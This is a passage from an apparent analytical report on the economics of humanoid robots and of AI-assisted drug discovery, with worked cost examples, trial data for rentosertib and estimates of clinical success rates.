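Chan reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that the average humanoid cost $46,000 in 2025. The other values in this example are assumptions for illustration. The robot lasts four years and works 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days. Maintenance costs 15% of the purchase price each year, and the owner requires a 10% return. The robot works at half a person's speed, one worker supervises four robots, and labour costs $25 an hour.

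The robot and its maintenance then cost about $21,400 a year, or $5.35 for each hour it runs. Supervision adds $6.25 an hour. Since the robot takes two hours to do what a person does in one, using it for an hour's worth of human work costs about $23, slightly less than the worker's $25. The table shows how that cost changes if one value is twice as bad or twice as good.

| Value in the example | Cost if twice as bad | Cost if twice as good |
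|---|---|---|
| Speed: half a person's | $46 | $12 |
| Supervision: one worker for four robots | $36 | $17 |
| Purchase price: $46,000 | $34 | $18 |
| Running time: 4,000 hours a year | $34 | $18 |
| Life: four years | $29 | $20 |

Speed matters most because it affects every other cost. If a robot needs its own full-time supervisor and works no faster than a person, it can't save money even if it is free. At the prices in the example, a robot that needs a quarter of a worker's time has to reach 46% of human speed to break even. Where labour costs $8 an hour, it would need to reach 92%.

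Reliability largely determines how much supervision a robot needs. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds makes 300 attempts an hour. If it succeeds 99% of the time and a worker takes a minute to fix each failure, one worker can look after 20 robots. At the 82% success rate in *WLA³*, the robot would fail 54 times an hour and take up almost all of one worker's time. Better software could therefore improve the economics more than cheaper hardware would.

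### Limits on manufacturing

Demand currently limits humanoid sales more than factory capacity does. Matrix Robotics, which sells a $99,000 humanoid, says it could deliver 5,000 in 2026 but has about 1,000 orders, according to Chan. State-owned companies placed many of the orders in China in 2025, and the government has warned of a possible bubble.

Parts could become scarce if demand for humanoid robots grew quickly. Each joint needs an actuator, usually a motor with gears and sensors. IDC forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030. If each had 30 actuators, they would need about 15 million in total, roughly four times the number in all the industrial robots installed in 2025, assuming six joints per industrial robot.

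Hands are a harder problem. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use, so most factory robots still use simple grippers or suction cups. Batteries limit how long a robot can work, because a larger battery adds weight for the robot to carry. If charging halved the running time in the example, an hour's worth of human work would cost $34. Swapping batteries would avoid most of that lost time but require spare batteries.

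China's dominance makes humanoid robots cheaper but their supply more vulnerable to trade disputes. Chinese companies made about 85% of humanoids in 2025, according to a Barclays estimate that Chan cites, and local parts help make their robots at least 20% cheaper than foreign models. If trade restrictions cut off that supply, companies elsewhere would have to pay more or build their own supply chains.

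Robot hardware is unlikely to become cheaper as quickly as computing. Morgan Stanley expects the average humanoid to cost about $21,000 in 2050, less than half its 2025 price. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) cites Brooks's view that smaller machines might bring prices down fourfold. The price-performance of AI chips has recently improved by 49% a year, a rate that produces a fourfold gain in about three and a half years.

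### Robots that build robots

Optimists expect growth to speed up as more robots enter service. AgiBot's chief scientist, Luo Jianlan, argues that deploying more robots produces more data and therefore better models. Robots could also supply the labour to make more robots. Yaskawa, a Japanese manufacturer, already uses robot arms to assemble robots.

The cost example gives a rough idea of how fast robots could build more robots. At $25 an hour, a $46,000 robot costs as much as 1,840 hours of labour. The robot in the example does 2,000 hours' worth of human work a year but needs 1,000 hours of supervision, so it saves 1,000 hours. If robots could do all the work of making a new robot, including its parts, each would take almost two years to produce another. If they worked at full human speed, it would take about seven months.

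This calculation leaves out materials, maintenance and factory machinery, and robots can't yet do most of the work. But it shows that rapid self-driven growth depends on the same improvements in speed and reliability that would make robots worth buying.

Robots could also ease the shortage of workers who build data centres and power equipment. But a construction site changes every day, so it is much closer to the unfamiliar settings where robot models fail than to a fixed workstation. Robots will therefore probably help in equipment factories before they help much on construction sites.

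### The dispute over dexterity

Brooks argued in September 2025 that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. He said machine learning had succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to record and represent the information that mattered, which they can't yet do for touch. Tesla and Figure, two American humanoid makers, were relying on video of people at work, which shows how hands move but not the forces they apply.

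He also doubts that the models learn the right thing. Most learn to link sensor readings directly to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The best reply to Brooks so far comes from a test he cited. His colleague Benjie Holson proposed 15 household challenges, such as using a key and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected robots to take years to complete them. Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company gave its model extra training for these tasks, as it explains in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The result shows that demonstrations can teach more dexterity than Holson expected, but not that a robot could do such chores cheaply or without the extra training.

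Researchers are also starting to collect touch data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels the forces on its joints, while the system records what the sensors detect. Brooks considers this promising but far from capturing everything a human hand can feel.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in March 2025 that useful robots were "a few-years-away problem", Scientific American reported. Huang and Brooks both have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells computers for robots and Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

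They could both be partly right. GEN-1 suggests that robots with learned controllers can soon do a growing number of repetitive jobs, many of which don't require human-like hands. The results from *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* support Brooks's doubts that a humanoid can take on almost any manual job. Brooks does expect plenty of humanoid robots within 15 years, but he thinks they won't look like people or today's humanoids.

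### Whether slower compute growth would hold robotics back

For now, collecting data takes much longer than training on it. Generalist's system could process 6.85 years of recordings in a day, so one pass through the 270,000 hours used to train GEN-0 would take about four and a half days. Collecting that much at 10,000 hours a week would take 27 weeks.

Compute will matter more as datasets grow, because small models stop benefiting from extra data. Training a model ten times as large on ten times as much data takes about 100 times the compute. Slower progress in language models would slow improvements in robots' planning. But robot developers start from a small share of the world's compute, so they could increase their use much faster than the total grows.

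Running the robots would take little of the available AI compute. If each of the 510,000 humanoids that IDC forecasts for 2030 used a whole H100 continuously, they would use less than 0.2% of the compute installed by then under constant spending. Even ten times as many robots would need far less capacity than the data centres that language models use now provide.

A loss of investor confidence would hurt robotics more than slower compute growth would, because robot companies have to pay for people, sensors and machines to collect data long before most can earn a profit.

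## Biotechnology as the next large use of AI

Drug developers, like robot makers, have to spend for years before they know whether a product works, and most of their products fail. AI would be worth a great deal to them if it reduced failures. So far it has mostly sped up the work before tests on patients.

### From idea to approval

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body, often a protein, that seems to drive a disease. Chemists then look for a drug molecule that acts on the target without doing too much harm elsewhere. They choose the best version as the preclinical candidate, test it in cells and animals, and ask a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to try it in people. Alex Zhavoronkov, chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, estimates that getting from discovery to development usually takes about four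 and a half years (City News Service, *AI-Driven Drug Research Hastens Discovery, But Can It Lead to Clinical Success?*, 2026).

Trials in people have three phases. The table gives the FDA's general figures, as collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Trial | People | Main question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | several months | about 70% |
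| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

At these rates, about 6% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. McKinsey's *From linear gates to learning loops* gives a higher success rate, around 13%, and finds that clinical development takes nearly 70% of all research spending.

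The process takes longer than the lengths in the table suggest, because companies also need time to plan each trial and find patients. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three phases, including the cost of failures and capital. Trials and the gaps between them grew longer in 2025, according to Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*.

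### Where AI helps now

Drug companies use AI at every stage, but much more in discovery than in trials. To find targets, they use software to detect patterns in genetic and tissue data. Novartis says AI helped it find five targets for kidney disease, according to a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Chemists can then use AlphaFold to predict the shape of a target protein and see where a drug might bind. Generative models produce molecules that would fit, and other models predict which are likely to be toxic.

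Chemists improve a molecule in cycles, in which they design new versions, make them, test them and use the results to design the next batch. Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the number of cycles from around eight to three and the length of each from eight weeks to four, so the process takes about 12 weeks instead of 64. At Novartis, the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate has fallen from three years to 18 to 24 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that it takes 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per project. These are the companies' own figures, and a change in the kind of project they take on could account for part of the gain.

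Automated laboratories could shorten the cycles further. Robots prepare and run the experiments, software analyses the results and a model chooses the next experiment. Insilico used an AI-driven automated laboratory to study its lung drug's target in ageing cells, and found that blocking the target reduced several markers of ageing. The company acknowledges that this doesn't make the drug an anti-ageing treatment. Bristol Myers Squibb says its next step is to connect its models to laboratory automation, and Anthropic opened its own laboratory in 2026. Automation lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but cells and animals still take just as long to respond to a drug.

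In clinical trials, the gains are smaller and less consistent. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on an asthma drug by using AI to analyse early biological data, which let it skip a study to choose the dose. Finding suitable patients has proved harder to speed up. In *AI is finding drugs faster*, Heffernan describes a randomised test in which research staff checked 355 cancer patients' charts to see who was eligible for a trial. Staff who used a language model were right 76.5% of the time and took 37.4 minutes per chart, compared with 71.1% and 37.8 minutes for staff without one.

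Some companies also simulate trials before a drugmaker runs them. One, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters forecasts for six trials before the results came out and was right about five, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. It correctly predicted that a Novartis drug would fail, though Novartis's chief executive had expected the drug to reach $5 billion in annual sales. But someone guessing success or failure at random would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time, so this record is too short to rely on.

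### What faster discovery would save

Suppose discovery takes five years, and trials and regulatory review take another seven. Heffernan cites industry average pass rates of 52% for phase 1 and 29% for phase 2. Assuming that 55% of the drugs that enter phase 3 win approval, 8.3% of those that enter phase 1 reach the market, so a company needs about 12 candidates for each approved drug.

Suppose also that each candidate costs $70 million to discover and test in the laboratory, $30 million in phase 1, $100 million in phase 2 and $450 million in phase 3. Including the failures, one approved drug then costs:

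12.1 × $70m + 12.1 × $30m + 6.3 × $100m + 1.8 × $450m ≈ $2.65 billion

That is close to Deloitte's estimate of $2.67 billion per drug at the 20 largest drugmakers in 2025, which Kulkarni reports in *Quantifying the ROI*. Trials make up 68% of the total, which agrees with McKinsey's figure.

| Change | Years to approval | Candidates per approved drug | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
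| None | 12 | 12.1 | $2.65 billion | none |
| Discovery takes one year and costs 80% less | 8 | 12.1 | $1.98 billion | 25% |
| 78% pass phase 1 instead of 52% | 12 | 8.0 | $2.25 billion | 15% |
| 45% pass phase 2 instead of 29% | 12 | 7.8 | $2.00 billion | 25% |
| 58% pass phase 2 | 12 | 6.0 | $1.73 billion | 35% |
| Faster, cheaper discovery and 45% pass phase 2 | 8 | 7.8 | $1.56 billion | 41% |

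Cutting drug discovery from five years to one shortens the whole process by a third and reduces the cost by a quarter, but 11 of every 12 candidates still fail. Even if discovery cost nothing, the total cost would fall by only 32%. Raising the phase 2 success rate to 45% saves as much money as the faster discovery and increases the number of approved drugs from 8 to 13 for every 100 that enter phase 1.

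The table understates the value of speed because it ignores the return that investors require while they wait. At a required return of 10% a year, a dollar spent 12 years before approval has to bring back $3.14, compared with $2.14 for a dollar spent eight years before approval.

### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI found both the target and the molecule. Insilico developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. The company's software identified the protein TNIK as a target, and a generative model designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that getting from target to preclinical candidate took roughly 18 months. The drug then passed a phase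 1 safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers.

In the phase 2a trial, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, without telling patients or doctors who received which. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the 17 who took the placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

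The gain of 98.4 mL exceeds the roughly 80 mL that *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives as the smallest clinically important difference. But with groups this small, chance could explain the result. The 95% confidence intervals are 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals puts the true difference between the groups anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 250 mL. The placebo result also changed. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico’s AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, Insilico first announced a fall of 62.3 mL, which made the drug's advantage look larger.

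Safety at the most promising dose is also uncertain. Seven of the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on the placebo. *TechBio 3.0* reports no serious events caused by the drug in that group, but a larger trial has to confirm this.

That trial began on 9 September 2026, when Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first phase 3 dose. It will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The trial register gives the end of October 2029 as the earliest expected date for the main results, so the trial will take about twice as long as the AI-assisted discovery did. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after its start if all goes well. Zhavoronkov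 said in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that once discovery ends, a company moves at the same pace as everyone else.

### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

Many claims about the success of AI-discovered drugs come from a 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 such molecules that had completed phase 1 trials had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. With so few molecules, the true success rate could be from about 68% to 97%. Heffernan reports newer estimates from the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews* and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, and Roland reports one from the IQVIA Institute, a healthcare research organisation.

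| Estimate | Phase 1 success | Phase 2 success | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG, 2024 | 80–90% | about 40% | 24 molecules through phase 1, fewer through phase 2 |
| *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, 2026 | 77.8% | 19.5% | 129 drugs, 5 of which had reached phase 3 |
| IQVIA Institute, 2026 | 75% | similar to comparable drugs | a small group of drugs from emerging companies |
| Oliver Wyman | none reported | 45% | 46 programmes, about half still running |
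| Industry average | 52% | 29% | all drugs |

The phase 1 advantage appears in every estimate that covers that phase. Phase 1 mainly tests the molecule itself, including its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI seems good at designing molecules with suitable drug properties. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, so a well-designed molecule can still fail there if the idea about the disease is wrong. Part of the advantage in phase 1 may also come from the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI drug programmes work on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely.

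The estimates of phase 2 success rates range from 19.5% to 45%, too widely to show whether AI helps. According to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, BCG found that its 40% estimate was no better than the historical average, while PitchBook compared the same 40% with a current average of 29% and saw an improvement. Insilico would benefit from claiming an advantage, but its co-chief executive, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials.

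Several prominent candidates have failed for ordinary reasons. Recursion tested REC-994 in people with a rare disorder of the brain's blood vessels. The drug was safe, but after 12 months neither patients nor doctors reported an improvement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Drug Discovery Trial Reveals Promise and Challenges of Using the Tech*. Recursion dropped it in May 2025 when longer-term results looked no different from the natural course of the disease. The company also dropped REC-2282, which had shrunk few tumours. Schrödinger stopped a leukaemia drug after linking it to two deaths in a phase 1 trial. Exscientia ended one programme because a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

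Regulators may already have approved an AI-discovered drug, depending on how the term is defined. AIAIAI.FYI counted none as of October 2026. But in September the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a drug for bile-duct cancer that Relay Therapeutics discovered by combining computer models, including machine learning, with laboratory experiments. The FDA should decide on another candidate, zasocitinib, in early 2027. Its discoverer, Nimbus, used physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people will probably also dispute whether that drug is AI-discovered.

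### Deals and returns

Investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled in two years to $8.4 billion in 2025, according to a McKinsey report that KSL cites. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives much larger totals, $43 billion in 2025 and $46 billion in the first half of 2026, because it adds licensing deals to investment.

Most of the money in drugmakers' AI deals is conditional. The drugmaker pays a small sum upfront and owes the rest only if a drug reaches agreed milestones, such as the start of phase 3 trials or approval. The 20 largest drugmakers signed at least 55 AI partnerships in five years, with over $770 million upfront and $38 billion in possible milestone payments, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*. The upfront share was therefore about 2%, and Singh (2026) found the same share in several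 of the largest deals of 2025 in *AI in drug discovery*. Eli Lilly's agreement with Insilico in March 2026 was worth up to $2.75 billion, of which $115 million, or 4%, was upfront, according to IntuitionLabs.

These payments already make Insilico profitable. In the first half of 2026, it made a net profit of $35.5 million on revenue of $106 million, which was nearly four times its revenue a year earlier. Almost all the revenue came from drug discovery and development work for partners, mostly through licensing fees and milestone payments. Insilico has no approved drug to sell. Its customers pay for promising candidates, and Ren says buyers of an existing candidate don't care whether AI or people designed it.

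Venture investors have waited longer for a return. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that these investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but that few of the resulting medicines have got past phase 2. Such companies are still raising money. In July 2026, the two-year-old Chai Discovery raised $400 million at a valuation of $3.8 billion.

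AI developers are also entering biotechnology. Anthropic sells research software called Claude Science, develops drugs on its own and with Bristol Myers Squibb, and is seeking pharmaceutical acquisitions, according to an investor quoted by Ya Libnan. GSK's chief scientist regards Anthropic as a competitor. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi do not let AI developers train on their proprietary data, which could hinder Anthropic because data is what it most lacks.

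### Decades of biology in a few years

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that powerful AI could achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. The essay argues that a small number of broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that a few very capable researchers make many of them. Many AI systems with similar ability could then make such discoveries perhaps ten times as often. Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, but expects AI to speed them up substantially too.

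Trials make a tenfold speed-up very hard to achieve for medicines. In the earlier example, a drug with a one-year discovery phase takes eight years to reach patients, so by the end of a decade only drugs begun in the first two years would be on sale. Money is also a limit. Even if no candidate failed, each drug in the example would still cost $650 million, so the same budget would pay for only about four times as many drugs.

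Amodei answers that better drugs need less testing. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes about a quarter as many patients. The FDA approved lirafugratinib on the basis of a single trial in which all 116 patients received the drug and tumours responded in 46% of them. If AI found many treatments with effects that large, trials would become much smaller and fewer would fail. Trials would not always become shorter, because researchers would still have to wait to see whether a slow disease gets worse or a side effect appears.

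Finding such treatments requires data that biologists don't yet have. Primack and Rychlewski describe a paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited", partly because data on cells is too sparse or messy. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt told an audience in Shanghai that scientists have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Automated laboratories can produce much more data on cells, but researchers can learn how a treatment affects people over several years only by studying people.

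The drug industry's history is another reason for caution. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, with "Moore" from Moore's law spelled backwards. Over the same period, scientists became vastly faster at reading genes and screening molecules. Those advances made individual steps cheaper but did not reduce the cost of producing a successful drug, and faster discovery with AI could have the same result.

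But Eroom's law is only a past trend, and costs have recently risen more slowly. McKinsey puts the cost of a successful new drug at about $2.5 billion in 2016 and $4 billion now. If it had doubled every nine years, it would have reached about $5.4 billion after ten years. Supporters of AI can also argue that earlier tools produced more candidates without improving the choice between them, whereas AI might predict which ones will fail, although the evidence from phase 2 doesn't yet show that it can.

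People who run drug research expect much smaller gains than Amodei does. Matt Truppo of Sanofi expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20–25% within two years and perhaps by half within five. In the example, halving discovery time would cut the total from 12 years to 9.5. Aliza Apple of Eli Lilly, speaking of AI companies that hope to cure all disease, said it "would be great for them to cure one" before discussing the rest. Established drugmakers have an interest in playing down new rivals, but their forecasts fit the trial results better than a tenfold speed-up does. Regulators could make larger gains possible by accepting shorter trials or simulated evidence, and in the autumn of 2026 American officials announced measures to speed up trials.

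### How much compute biology needs

Models built specifically for biology have needed little compute compared with language models. AlphaFold was trained on 16 of Google's chips, and GPT-4 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's. AI drug companies also seem to use relatively little compute, since the entire $8.4 billion invested in them in 2025 is about a sixth of what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. This comparison leaves out large drugmakers and Google DeepMind, but it suggests that slower growth in the world's compute would hold biology back much less than a shortage of data or trial patients would.

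Biology could use far more compute if drug researchers came to rely on AI agents. If 100,000 drug researchers each used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, as the median researcher at OpenAI does, they would spend $60 billion over 250 working days. That is over 40% of the $140 billion the industry spends each year on human trials, according to KSL. Drug companies would probably pay that much only if the agents helped them avoid a large share of failed trials.
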